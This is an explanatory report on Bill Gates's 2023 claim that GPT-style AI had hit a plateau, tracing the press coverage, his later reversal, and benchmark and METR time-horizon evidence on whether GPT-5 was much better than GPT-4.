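# Bill Gates's 2023 claim that GPT-style AI had reached a plateau

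## What Gates told Handelsblatt, and the reasons he gave

In October 2023, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told the German business newspaper Handelsblatt that GPT technology, the kind of AI behind the chatbot ChatGPT, had reached a plateau. He did not expect GPT-5, the next model in the series, to be much better than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. He also predicted that AI would become more accurate and much cheaper within two to five years. The plateau remark made headlines in English, and Gates later changed his mind about it.

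Gates gave the interview in Dakar, Senegal, according to BizPac Review, a partisan American news site that printed the longest translated quotations. He was in the city for the yearly meeting of Grand Challenges, a programme of grants for global health research that his foundation helped start. In his speech there on 9 October, *Grand Challenges Annual Meeting 2023*, Gates (2023) called AI a technology "still in its formative stages" and asked that poor countries share in it from the start. The interview probably took place around then. English-language coverage had begun by 26 October, when Das (2023) published *ChatGPT, Generative AI have peaked, OpenAI's GPT-5 won't be much better*.

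### GPT models, pretraining and scaling

GPT stands for generative pre-trained transformer. A transformer is a type of neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The developer feeds the network an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web, and has it predict each next piece of text (a word or part of a word) from what came before. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct continuations more probable. Nobody programs in grammar or chemistry, and the network learns whatever it does of them because that improves its predictions. Post-training is everything developers do to the model afterwards, including turning the raw text predictor into a usable assistant.

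OpenAI built its numbered series largely by repeating this method at larger scale. GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and wrote fluent paragraphs that soon became incoherent. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion and could often translate a sentence or answer a quiz question after a few examples in the prompt. ChatGPT, which ran on a refined descendant of GPT-3, brought the technology to the public in November 2022. GPT-4 followed four months later. OpenAI kept its size secret, but it was clearly better than GPT-3 at exams, programming and following complicated instructions.

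This strategy is called scaling, and it means using more parameters, more text and more compute, which is the amount of calculation used in training. It had some quantitative support. From 2020 onwards, researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere had published scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict how a model's error at guessing text will shrink as the model and its training data grow. The formulas do not predict which new abilities will come with a given drop in error, so two well-informed people could accept the same formula and still disagree about how useful the next model would be.

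Each numbered GPT model had been a large step up from the last, so most observers assumed that OpenAI would build a GPT-5 and that it would be a similar advance. In October 2023 the model was still hypothetical. The Decoder's *Bill Gates does not expect GPT-5 to be much better than GPT-4*, a news article on the interview, treated the start of its training as an open question and mentioned rumours that OpenAI's then-current prototypes were meant mainly to lower running costs.

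### The plateau

Gates presumably spoke English, Handelsblatt printed his words in German, and reporters then translated the German back, so the English quotations may not match his exact words. "We have reached a plateau" is the best-attested sentence. BizPac Review and *Bill Gates stated two years ago*, a later article from the German gaming site Mein-MMO, both printed it as a direct quotation. BizPac Review presents the more specific prediction, that the next version "will not be much better than the current GPT-4", as the newspaper's text, so it could be a journalist's paraphrase of something looser.

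Gates acknowledged that others disagreed. According to The Decoder, he said that "many good people" at OpenAI, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, were convinced GPT-5 would be significantly better than GPT-4. He also said that he could be wrong. Nearly all the coverage, even the most sensational, includes that admission, so there is little doubt he made it. Das's headline nevertheless said generative AI had "peaked", which is a stronger word than "plateau", and his introduction added that GPT-5 would bring no major new features. None of the quoted remarks supports the claim about features.

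The accounts disagree about whether Gates called the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 "incredible". The Decoder and Das both reported that he did, and TechStory, a smaller news site, paraphrased him as finding it remarkable. BizPac Review wrote that he did not. This is most likely a slip, because the sentence in BizPac Review opens with a concession that Gates was negative about GPT-5, which makes sense only if something positive about the earlier models follows.

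The Decoder presented the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 as Gates's benchmark for a major improvement. That jump covers two generations and about four years, so someone who holds GPT-5 to that standard expects one generation to bring as much improvement as two. They could call GPT-5 disappointing even if it improved on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 improved on GPT-3. Gates gave no test score or task to define "much better".

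It is also unclear how long he thought the plateau would last. Das wrote of an "initial stagnation", TechStory of a temporary one, and Mein-MMO of a limit that the technology could not pass quickly, which all suggest a pause. The Decoder's "ceiling" sounds more permanent, though it referred to current generative AI.

Gates's word "plateau" also leaves unclear what had levelled off. He may have meant a pretraining plateau, in which making models bigger and training them on more text no longer produces large gains. Or he may have meant a capability plateau, in which models have stopped getting much better, whatever method their developers try. The first could be true without the second if developers found some other way to improve their models. In the autumn of 2023 few people outside the laboratories had reason to separate the two, since pretraining at greater scale had driven most of the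 visible progress.

### Cheaper and more accurate AI

Handelsblatt began its summary of the interview, as translated by BizPac Review, by reporting that Gates "predicts rapid progress for artificial intelligence". He expected AI software to become more accurate and less expensive over the next two to five years, enough to make new and reliable applications possible.

Gates said that training a large language model was still expensive, but that the cost of answering a single query had fallen from about ten cents to "probably more like three cents". BizPac Review and TechStory both reported these figures, a drop of 70 percent, but neither reported when a query cost ten cents or which model the figures referred to. The cost also depends heavily on the length of the question and answer, so the figures are best treated as a rough estimate from a well-connected person.

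Gates saw hardware as the main obstacle to further cuts. Developers train and run these models on specialised chips, mostly from the American company Nvidia, and some cost around $30,000 each and use a lot of power. Gates expected competition to end the chip shortage. He told Handelsblatt that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and five to ten other companies were working on rival chips, and that all of them relied on the same specialised manufacturers and production tools. He therefore thought that Nvidia had no absolute advantage in know-how and that buyers would get their chips from one firm or another.

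He also expected researchers to work out what goes on inside the models. "It's weird, we know the algorithm, but we don't really know how it works," he said, in The Decoder's translation. Engineers completely understand the algorithm, meaning the training procedure, but they cannot interpret the billions of unlabeled numbers it produces. Gates thought they would be able to in "the next decade", which could mean within ten years or during the 2030s. The Decoder's coverage is inconsistent on this point. The body of its article has the problem fully solved in that period, while an attached summary has understandable AI "not expected until the next decade".

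Gates had mostly medical uses in mind, such as developing drugs and vaccines faster and giving people in developing countries health advice through their smartphones. In Dakar, his foundation had just announced $30 million for an AI platform in Africa (ITWeb Africa, *Gates Foundation announces $30m AI investment for Africa*), and he mentioned in his speech grants to 50 innovators in low- and middle-income countries who were trying out AI in their work. An AI no more capable than GPT-4 would be very valuable for such purposes if it were cheap and reliable. Reliability matters because a chatbot might invent a dosage, and some patients have no doctor to check it. He also talked about better climate models and heat-tolerant crops, and declined to guess when artificial general intelligence, software able to learn any task a person can, might arrive.

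Gates seems to have seen no conflict between this forecast and the plateau, and the two can be consistent. Engineers can make a technology's existing abilities cheaper and less error-prone after it stops gaining new ones, as happened with many consumer products. But accuracy is a large part of what people mean by a better language model. If GPT-5 made far fewer mistakes than GPT-4, that would support his forecast but count against his claim about GPT-5, and he did not say how he would judge that result.

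### The missing argument

The published accounts contain almost no technical argument for the plateau. The Decoder reported that Gates said there were "many reasons" to believe in it, and Das called the reasons compelling, but neither gave any of them. Gates cited no measurement, scaling law or failed experiment in any of the coverage. He did mention the cost of training and the price of chips, which could support an economic case that scaling would stall. However, he expected those costs to fall, and nobody reported that he linked them to the plateau.

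Readers filled the gap with their own explanations. In *Bill Gates feels Generative AI has plateaued*, a discussion thread on the forum site Lemmy, one commenter compared generative AI to self-driving cars, where the easy parts came quickly and the last 10 percent proved extremely hard. More computing might solve the hard problems in theory, the commenter added, but at a price nobody would pay. Another argued that developers had already scraped the whole web and were running out of training data, and that training on machine-written text made the output worse. A third thought Gates was hasty and only partly correct, and saw compute as the real limit because GPT-4 had mostly added parameters and calculation to an old design. People were debating these arguments in 2023, and some were serious, but here they came from anonymous forum users and should not be attributed to Gates.

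### Gates's standing and his earlier doubts

With no argument to examine, readers in 2023 had to judge the claim largely by who was making it. Gates was better placed than most commentators because he knew OpenAI's leaders and their thinking, and still advised Microsoft although he had left its daily business. Mollman (2023) reported in *Bill Gates says A.I. like ChatGPT is 'every bit as important'* that in February 2023 he was spending about a tenth of his time with Microsoft's product teams. Microsoft was by then OpenAI's main backer. In *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons*, Pringle (2023) put its investment at $13 billion. If anything, these ties gave Gates a reason to promote GPT-5, so his scepticism looks sincere. That is some evidence that he had grounds for it, but it doesn't show what they were.

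Gates had underestimated this technology before, as he has acknowledged. He had been meeting OpenAI's team since 2016. In a 2025 Microsoft Research podcast, he recalled that even when OpenAI reached GPT-3, he did not think its language models would learn the way a person does who reads a biology book and can then use the knowledge. He had assumed that a machine would need "an explicit way of encoding knowledge, not an implicit statistical training". He had told Forbes much the same in February 2023. According to The Decoder's summary of that interview, he had not believed that models without explicit symbolic logic (rules and facts written in a form a program can manipulate step by step) would scale, until OpenAI convinced him otherwise.

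A test that Gates devised changed his mind. He described it in his March 2023 essay *The Age of AI has Begun*, which Prakash (2023) covered at the time in *Bill Gates says the 'age of A.I. has begun'*. In mid-2022 he challenged OpenAI to build a model that could pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, a college-level test for American school pupils, by answering questions it had not been specifically trained on. He chose biology because the exam asks for critical thinking as well as facts, and he thought the task would take two or three years. That September the team came back with an early version of GPT-4. It answered 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly and wrote answers to six open-ended ones, and an outside expert gave it a 5, the top mark. Gates had therefore already underestimated scaling once before he made the plateau claim.

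For some months afterwards, Gates was an enthusiastic advocate of the technology. In the Forbes interview he ranked it with the personal computer and the internet. In a Handelsblatt podcast that same February, separate from the Dakar conversation, he said that AI had until then been able to read and write but "could not understand the content", as Fortune (2023) reported, and he presented ChatGPT as changing that. In his March essay, he acknowledged that the models invented hotels and struggled with mathematics, but wrote that "none of these are fundamental limitations" and that developers would largely fix them in less than two years. He also wrote that whatever limits AI had would be "gone before we know it".

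Seven months later, Gates was talking of a plateau, and his estimate for reliable AI had lengthened from under two years to between two and five. The two statements are somewhat closer than they look, because he had already written in the essay that recent breakthroughs had brought the field no closer to "strong" AI and that general intelligence could be anywhere from a decade to a century away. But the longer estimate is a real change. The coverage of the interview doesn't support either of two possible explanations, that his old suspicion of purely statistical learning had returned or that he had heard something discouraging from the people he advised.

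## Who agreed, who disagreed, and how Gates changed his mind

In 2023 the press mostly repeated the claim. GPT-5 did not exist yet, so reporters had nothing to check it against, and some made it stronger, as Das did with "peaked". BizPac Review's 1 November article had a headline about generative AI gaining no more skills. On Lemmy, the opening post of the thread *Bill Gates feels Generative AI has plateaued* reported Gates as saying that GPT-5 "will not be any better", omitting the "much" in the translated interview.

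### Altman and Scott

Sam Altman was the one person Gates named as disagreeing with him, but six months before the interview Altman had said something that partly supports Gates. In April 2023, he told an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that "we're at the end of the era" of "giant, giant models" and that OpenAI would improve them in other ways. He compared the race for more parameters to the chip industry's old race for higher clock speeds, which had become a poor guide to what a chip could do. He also said that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5.

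But Altman was talking about parameters, and a developer can use more compute without adding parameters by training a model for longer on more text. He never suggested that models would stop improving. At the Cambridge Union in November 2023, a few weeks after Gates's interview appeared, Altman said that OpenAI could still push language models a long way, but that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would take another breakthrough.

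Altman was optimistic about GPT-5 itself throughout. In January 2024, on Gates's own podcast, he predicted "a very steep improvement curve" for at least the next five or ten years. That March he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he expected the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4 to equal the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3. This is more useful than most such forecasts because it sets a standard of one generation's worth of progress, though that is a lower bar than the two generations Gates seems to have had in mind. At Stanford University in April, Altman said that GPT-5 would be a lot smarter than GPT-4 and that "we are not near the top of this curve".

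In November 2024, after press reports that new models were gaining less from pretraining than their developers had hoped, Altman posted "there is no wall" on X, without giving any data. The post is as ambiguous as Gates's "plateau". OpenAI had already released its first reasoning model, which uses more compute on each answer, so Altman could have believed the reports about pretraining and still denied that there was a wall. He had seen unreleased models that outsiders had not, which counts in his favour. But OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion the month before from investors who expected the next models to be much better.

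Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, made a more careful argument. On a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital in July 2024, he said that "we're not at diminishing marginal returns on scale-up". He thought progress was exponential, but that outsiders could see it only every couple of years, because it takes that long to build a supercomputer and train a model on it. In between, people see no progress and conclude that there is none. This is probably the best reply to Gates's original claim, which he made only seven months after the release of GPT-4, but nobody can refute it until the next model arrives. Scott had also championed Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, and the company was spending heavily on data centres that would pay off only if he was right.

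### "Two more turns of the crank"

Gates had already changed his mind by the time Scott spoke. In late June 2024, he appeared with Adam Brotman, co-author of a book on AI in business, on the Next Big Idea Club podcast episode *Bill Gates Says Superhuman AI May Be Closer Than You Think*. Brotman observed that the leading models had clustered around GPT-4's level on benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), and that some people took this for a plateau. Brotman added that most of the researchers he followed expected the scaling laws to hold for at least a couple more years. He asked Gates for his view and whether he was hoping for a plateau.

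Gates answered only the first question. "We have probably two more turns of the crank on scaling," he said. He expected developers to achieve this by training on video and getting very good at synthetic data, which is computer-generated training material. He did not define a turn, but if it means roughly one model generation, he now expected both GPT-5 and its successor to benefit from scaling. That is hard to reconcile with a plateau already reached in October 2023.

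But he called scaling "not the most interesting dimension". He thought the most interesting was metacognition, a system's ability to step back and consider how to approach a problem, including how much the answer matters, how to check it and which tools would help. The models of the time produced one token, or piece of text, after another, and he found it "mind-blowing that that works at all". In his Sudoku example, a model that fills in the top left-hand square first has committed to an answer before working out the rest, so it fails on puzzles above a certain complexity. Gates expected some progress on this in 2025 and a complete solution only some time later. He thought extreme accuracy was already coming within reach in confined areas, including some mathematics and health questions.

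This may be the argument missing from the coverage of the Handelsblatt interview. If the weakness lies in how a model reasons, a bigger model of the same kind might keep making the same sort of mistake, which would be a reason to expect little from GPT-5. But Gates did not connect this weakness to his doubts about GPT-5, and he may have worked out the idea after the interview.

Gates still expected AI to progress. He said that it "will reach superhuman levels", and that naysayers must be "pretty creative" to claim that nothing gigantic had happened yet. He said GPT-4 was in many respects already superhuman in fluency, but not in accuracy. He likened it to a white-collar worker who was still a little crazy, and thought developers would fix this over a period of years. He also admitted again that he had not foreseen how far scaling would go after GPT-3: "I didn't predict that and very few people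 did".

In *Bill Gates on the Next 'Big Frontier' of Generative AI*, the lawyer and blogger Ralph Losey transcribed the passage, dated the interview to 29 June and raised two objections. He argued that skilled users could already supply the missing metacognition by prompting a model to plan its answer and check its work, and that metacognition might emerge from further scaling alone. The second objection is more serious for Gates because he treated scaling and metacognition as separate dimensions.

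OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, came out that September, somewhat ahead of Gates's timetable. Its developers had used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to get the model to work through a problem in writing before answering. They did not program the strategies by hand, and bigger pretraining alone did not produce them, so neither man was quite right. Relying on secondary sources, Losey also listed Altman among those who thought scaling alone would lead to AGI, but Altman's remarks in Cambridge suggest he did not think so.

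### Marcus's case against scaling

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of large language models, called the clip "a huge breath of fresh air". He agreed completely with Gates about metacognition and asked why anyone should wait for it. He estimated that two more rounds of scaling would probably cost more than $100 billion, and that the result would be unlikely to reach AGI "or ever be reliable". He added that few people would work on anything else as long as the funding went to scaling, so on this view a lack of rival methods reflects only how the money was spent.

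Marcus also doubted that metacognition could work without the explicit symbols of older AI research. A system needs something definite to reflect on, and he did not see how it could reflect on its own reasoning over "uninterpretable black boxes". Gates had held a similar view until OpenAI talked him out of it. On the podcast, Gates said he wanted a change to the "underlying reasoning algorithm", but he did not mention symbols.

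On 2 July, Fortune (2024) set out the broader argument in an article about Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had just published a long treatise forecasting AGI within a few years. Aschenbrenner expected part of the progress to come from "unhobbling", or removing the handicaps that keep existing models from using their abilities. His critics answered that models struggle with reliability and truthfulness because of their basic design, that neither greater scale nor a clever method would solve this, and that the available fixes were makeshift. This is the strongest version of the case for a plateau, because it implies that models will stay unreliable however much developers spend on them.

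Fortune placed Gates "on the fringes" of this camp, which overstates his agreement with it. He expected developers to fix the unreliability within years, while Marcus thought the current approach might never fix it. Both thought the next important gains would not come from making models larger.

Marcus had a professional stake in the dispute. He has long argued for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols, and he hoped that "its moment is finally coming". His essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* appeared in March 2022, a year before GPT-4, so he had already predicted a limit too early once. He accused technology leaders of having a stake too, writing that they had found they could raise their companies' valuations by hinting that AGI was imminent.

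### August 2025: a prediction come true?

A year later Gates sounded different again, telling CNN that AI was "improving at a rate that surprises me." *Bill Gates says AI is moving at a speed that 'surprises'* (Coacci, 2025) reported the remarks on 1 August. He gave the example of deep research, a feature that gathers and summarises sources on a complicated question, which he said he used a few times a day, partly for fun. He added that AI could not yet do the most complex programming, and that people in the field disagreed about whether that was a year or two away or closer to ten.

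OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August to a poor reception, and several outlets, including Windows Central and the gaming sites Gamepressure and Mein-MMO, then rediscovered the Handelsblatt quotation. In *Bill Gates already said 2 years ago that ChatGPT-5 wouldn't be a revolution*, on Gamepressure, Zbigniew Woznicki contrasted OpenAI's promises with the community's negative reaction and concluded that Gates seemed to have seen it coming. The financial news service Benzinga also covered the prediction. A summary of its article on the site AllMind, *Bill Gates Predicted In 2023 That GPT-5 Wouldn't Be 'Significantly Better'*, called the prediction largely validated and listed bugs, slower responses, a blander tone and mixed results on independent benchmarks.

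Only the benchmarks in this evidence bear directly on whether GPT-5 was more capable, since bugs and a dull tone can spoil the launch of a very good model. Users in August 2025 were also mostly comparing GPT-5 with whatever they had used the week before, and OpenAI had released several better models since the original GPT-4 that Gates was talking about. The Benzinga headline attributed the phrase "significantly better" to Gates's own forecast, but The Decoder had used it to describe the hopes of people at OpenAI. These outlets credited Gates with foreseeing a slowdown even though he had said about a week earlier that the speed of progress surprised him.

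### Gates in 2026

Gates used the word "plateau" again in his annual letter of 9 January 2026, this time to reject the idea. *Read Bill Gates's 2026 annual letter in full* (Pringle, 2026) reprints the text. Gates wrote that when people predict that AGI or humanoid robots will arrive soon and then miss their deadlines, others conclude that these things will never happen. He saw no upper limit on how intelligent AI could become, and believed that "the advances will not plateau before exceeding human levels". This rules out a lasting capability plateau below human level but is consistent with a temporary one in 2023, and the letter does not discuss pretraining. Part of his other forecast had not yet come true. About medical advice from AI, he wrote that developers "still have work to do on reliability", a little over two years into the two to five he had allowed.

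Programming seems to have changed his mind the most. In September 2026 he told Ezra Klein of The New York Times that by the end of 2025 Anthropic's Claude models could program as well as he could. The Russian site InoSMI translated the interview as *Просто безумие* (2026), or "Simply madness". Gates considers programming his strongest skill, and he was obsessed with it from age 13 to 24. In an earlier Times interview, printed in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), he said the shock came in 2026, when he looked closely at the programming tool Claude Code. He called such systems "in a meaningful sense better than I am". Only the graphical user interface in 1980 and OpenAI's demonstration at his house in 2022 had stunned him as much. This is one man's impression, but he can judge programming at first hand, and in mid-2025 he had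 told CNN that AI could not yet do the hardest part of it.

On 26 August 2026, Gates published a nearly 6,000-word essay on the dangers of AI, *The choices we make about AI now are critical*. It covers job losses, cyberattacks, engineered diseases and the possibility that people will lose control of AI. He proposed new national and international institutions, a tax on AI use, and reserving some jobs for humans. He told Axios that "on the current course and speed" there was "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" (Fried, 2026, *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*). In 2024 he did not answer Brotman's question about rooting for a plateau, but in the essay he wrote that he would probably support a credible plan to slow AI down worldwide, though he did not expect anyone to produce one.

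The pace of progress was part of his reason for speaking out. In an article printed by The Philadelphia Inquirer, a reporter paraphrased him as saying that recent improvements had far surpassed his expectations. He told GeekWire that he had once thought of losing control of AI as a problem for "many years from now" and was no longer sure. In the autumn he went further, saying that AI had crossed danger thresholds in biology and cybersecurity early in the year, according to Constantin's *The most dangerous thing* (2026). He said much the same on the podcast Decoder in October, according to *比尔·盖茨最新访谈* (2026), on the Chinese site Huxiu.

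In December he wrote to the incoming US Congress, in *My open letter to Congress about AI*, that AI would soon be substantially better than people at most tasks and that "there is no limit to how much better it can become". He added that new models make fewer mistakes as researchers improve their ability to check their own work, which is part of what he had called metacognition two years earlier. Gates was campaigning for regulation, which gave him a reason to stress how fast the technology is moving, but he had told CNN of his surprise a year before the campaign began.

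No statement has turned up in which Gates mentions his 2023 forecast, though he gave many long interviews in 2026 and may have mentioned it in one of them. Klein began his interview by confronting Gates with an old remark, but it was from 1995, when Gates told the talk-show host David Letterman that there had been practically no progress towards a computer that could think. The closest Gates has come to a retraction is his general admission that progress outran his expectations. His change of mind is therefore an inference from his later comments, though a solid one for AI capabilities as a whole. He has taken back much less about pretraining. His most specific later comment on it is from June 2024, when he said that scaling had about two more turns left and that the more interesting gains lay elsewhere.

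## Was GPT-5 much better than GPT-4?

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, almost two years after Gates's interview. It was much better than the GPT-4 he had been talking about, but only somewhat better than the strongest model OpenAI already offered. Much of the argument that August was between people who were comparing GPT-5 with different models.

### The yardstick and the baseline

Gates's standard for a large improvement was apparently two generations of progress, and Altman's was one. GPT-5 came one generation and 29 months after GPT-4. In the ordinary sense, a new model is "much better" if it can do a lot that the old one could not.

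The choice of baseline matters at least as much. In October 2023, "GPT-4" meant the model released that March, apart from minor updates. By August 2025, hardly anyone used it. ChatGPT's standard model was GPT-4o, a faster successor from May 2024, and paying users could also choose o3, a reasoning model from April 2025. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), lists the models that GPT-5 replaced in ChatGPT. The original GPT-4 is not on the list because OpenAI had already removed it from ChatGPT. Users had already received most of the improvement since 2023 through earlier releases.

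The March 2023 version of GPT-4 is the right baseline for judging Gates's claim. Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4o and o3 is more useful for explaining why so many people thought he had been right.

### Exam scores

In its launch material, OpenAI compares GPT-5 with its recent models, not with the original GPT-4. GPT-4's headline results don't help much with the comparison either, because it already scored 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, so no successor could gain more than 14 points there. The best side-by-side figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects test results for hundreds of models.

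One test that still had room for improvement was GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Each question has four options, so guessing earns about 25%. The original GPT-4 scored 36%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)*, and GPT-5 scored 86%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5*. On a mock version of the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school pupils, GPT-4 solved 1% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-4 (Jun 2023)*, and GPT-5 solved 91%. Guessing is almost useless there because each answer is a whole number of up to three digits.

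These are enormous gains, but both tests suit a reasoning model unusually well because their problems have definite answers that can be reached by working through many steps. The results are poor evidence of how much better GPT-5 was at tasks like writing a letter.

Epoch AI also combines results from many tests into one capabilities index, which allows comparisons between models that took different tests. It fixed the index's arbitrary scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The table published with Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts GPT-4 at 125.8, GPT-4o at 128.3 and o3 at 146.8. GPT-4's score has an uncertainty range of about 115 to 133, and a later edition of the index puts it at 122. GPT-5 therefore leads GPT-4 by roughly 24 to 28 points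 and o3 by about three.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI systems can do on their own, tests models on tasks closer to real work, in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It estimates how long each task would take a skilled person, mostly by timing paid professionals. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools such as a command line, then attempts each task several times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model runs, and agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

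METR first estimated GPT-4's horizon at 5.4 minutes and GPT-5's at 138 minutes, about 25 times as long. In January 2026 it expanded its task collection from 170 to 228 tasks and doubled the number of very long ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the estimates to 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, about 61 times as long, so the size of the gap depends a good deal on the choice of tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a further correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which would still leave GPT-5 at roughly 170 minutes or more.

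The estimates are very uncertain, but GPT-5's range is still far above GPT-4's. METR's January range is 117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5 and 1.6 to 6.9 minutes for GPT-4, so the low end for GPT-5 is 17 times the high end for GPT-4. GPT-5's lead over o3 is much less certain, because o3's range of 74 to 201 minutes overlaps with GPT-5's.

A horizon of two or three hours does not mean that GPT-5 could do any two-hour job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most office work lacks, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. The human times are for someone new to the project, so an experienced employee would often be quicker. These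 are good reasons not to treat the horizon as a forecast about jobs, but they matter less when comparing two models on the same tasks.

The table compares GPT-5 with each of the three baselines. The test scores come from Epoch AI's pages for the two models already cited, as well as its pages for *GPT-4o (May 2024)* and *o3*. The time horizons are METR's January 2026 estimates.

| Baseline | GPQA Diamond | Gain on Epoch's index | Time horizon | Was GPT-5 much better? |
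|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 36% to 86% | about 24 points | 3.5 to 214 minutes | Yes |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 49% to 86% | about 22 points | 5 to 214 minutes | Yes |
| o3 (April 2025) | 82% to 86% | about 3 points | 121 to 214 minutes | Somewhat better |

GPT-4o came out roughly midway between the original GPT-4 and o3, but its capabilities are much closer to GPT-4's. People who used only GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, therefore missed most of the progress made before GPT-5, while subscribers who used o3 every day had already seen it.

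### One generation's progress, or two?

Epoch AI compared the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and found dramatic gains in both. For each jump, it chose tests that people in the field often cited at the time and that the older model struggled with, then counted the percentage points gained. It could not use the same tests for both jumps because, by the time GPT-5 came out, the leading models were getting close to full marks on most tests where GPT-3 had scored at all. Where it had no result for the original GPT-4, it used a later version, which makes the second jump look smaller than it was.

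This comparison is weak because a large gain is likely in either period if the tests are ones that the older model failed and people still cared about. Epoch AI itself called the approach naive. It shows that GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4 at solving problems that were hard in 2023, but it can't establish that the two jumps were equal.

METR's original task collection is better for that purpose because it covers all three models. GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. The second increase was smaller, but it took about 29 months rather than 33. In both periods, the time horizon doubled roughly every six months. Two early testers gave reporters a similar account shortly before GPT-5's launch, saying that it was a great improvement on GPT-4 but a smaller one than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3.

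On Epoch's capabilities index, GPT-5 scores about 24 points above GPT-4. That is roughly the same as GPT-4's lead of about 21 points over InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. However, the range for InstructGPT's score of 104.6 is very wide, and the original GPT-3 would probably score lower.

Altman had predicted that the two jumps would be equal, and he was about right. GPT-5 falls short if its improvement over GPT-4 has to match the two-generation jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 alone multiplied the time horizon by 36, and the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 must have been larger, since GPT-2 was weaker than GPT-3. On the same tasks, GPT-5 multiplied GPT-4's time horizon by 25. The ratio was 61 on METR's newer tasks, but METR has not re-tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 on those, so it can't be compared with the earlier jumps. The two-generation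 standard is the most generous reading of Gates's forecast, but it would make the forecast much less interesting, because few people expected one new model to repeat four years of progress.

### A bad launch

In ChatGPT, GPT-5 was a system of several models. A fast model answered most questions, a slower reasoning model called GPT-5 thinking took the hard ones, and a program called a router decided which to use. The newsletter issue *AISN 61 OpenAI Releases GPT-5* described the two models as an improved 4o and something like o3. The day after the release, Altman said that the router had broken and been out of service for part of the first day, and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result.

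OpenAI had also removed the older models from the menu without warning. Some users had used different models for different jobs, and others were attached to GPT-4o's warmer manner. About 3,000 people signed a petition to get an old model back, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Users also complained about short, flat answers and about usage limits. When they reached a limit, ChatGPT switched them to a smaller version of the model.

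Most of these complaints are about the product, not the model's ability. The router is a harder case, because it determined how much of GPT-5's ability a user got. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) found that GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting set a new record on the firm's index, but at its lowest setting was near the level of GPT-4.1, a model released in April 2025. The lowest setting is not quite the same as ChatGPT's fast model, so the comparison is rough. Still, a user whose questions all went to the fast model could have seen little improvement.

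### Marcus and Rovatsos

Two reviews from the following days did address the model's ability. Gary Marcus, the critic of scaling who had welcomed Gates's remarks in 2024, called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". In *GPT-5*, Marcus (2025) granted that it was "not a terrible model" and got several of his questions right, but considered it only the latest incremental advance. He wrote that it was barely better than Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI had released a month earlier, and was worse on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles. He was right about ARC-AGI-2, where Epoch AI lists GPT-5 at 10% and Grok 4 at 16%.

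His comparison is uneven, though. He recalled GPT-4 as a radical advance over GPT-3, a model almost three years older, but measured GPT-5 against a rival that was four weeks old. GPT-4 would have looked less radical next to its immediate predecessor, GPT-3.5, which is only about seven points below it on Epoch's index. The forecaster Peter Wildeford made similar observations about rivals but drew a milder conclusion. In *GPT-5*, he found that the model was level with Google's and xAI's best on science questions and that its gain in advanced mathematics was in line with the existing trend. *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, blamed expectations for the story that AI was hitting a wall.

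Marcus's more serious point was that GPT-5 "still fails in all the same qualitative ways" as earlier models. It broke the rules of chess, invented facts and mishandled the parts of objects in pictures. This is compatible with higher average scores, since a model can get far more questions right and still make absurd mistakes that no competent person would. The pictures are weaker evidence than the chess because, as Marcus acknowledged, ChatGPT may have used an older model to draw them. He also cited a new Arizona State University study as proof that reasoning models fail outside the range of their training data, but the study tested small models trained from scratch under controlled conditions, not GPT-5.

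In an article published on 11 August, which the University of Edinburgh reprinted as *GPT-5*, the computer scientist Michael Rovatsos asked whether AI had plateaued. He thought GPT-5's main technical novelty was its router. OpenAI had not claimed any new algorithm or new data for the reasoning model, so he speculated that it might be existing models queried repeatedly. If so, he wrote, OpenAI might in effect be admitting that language models could not improve much further towards artificial general intelligence.

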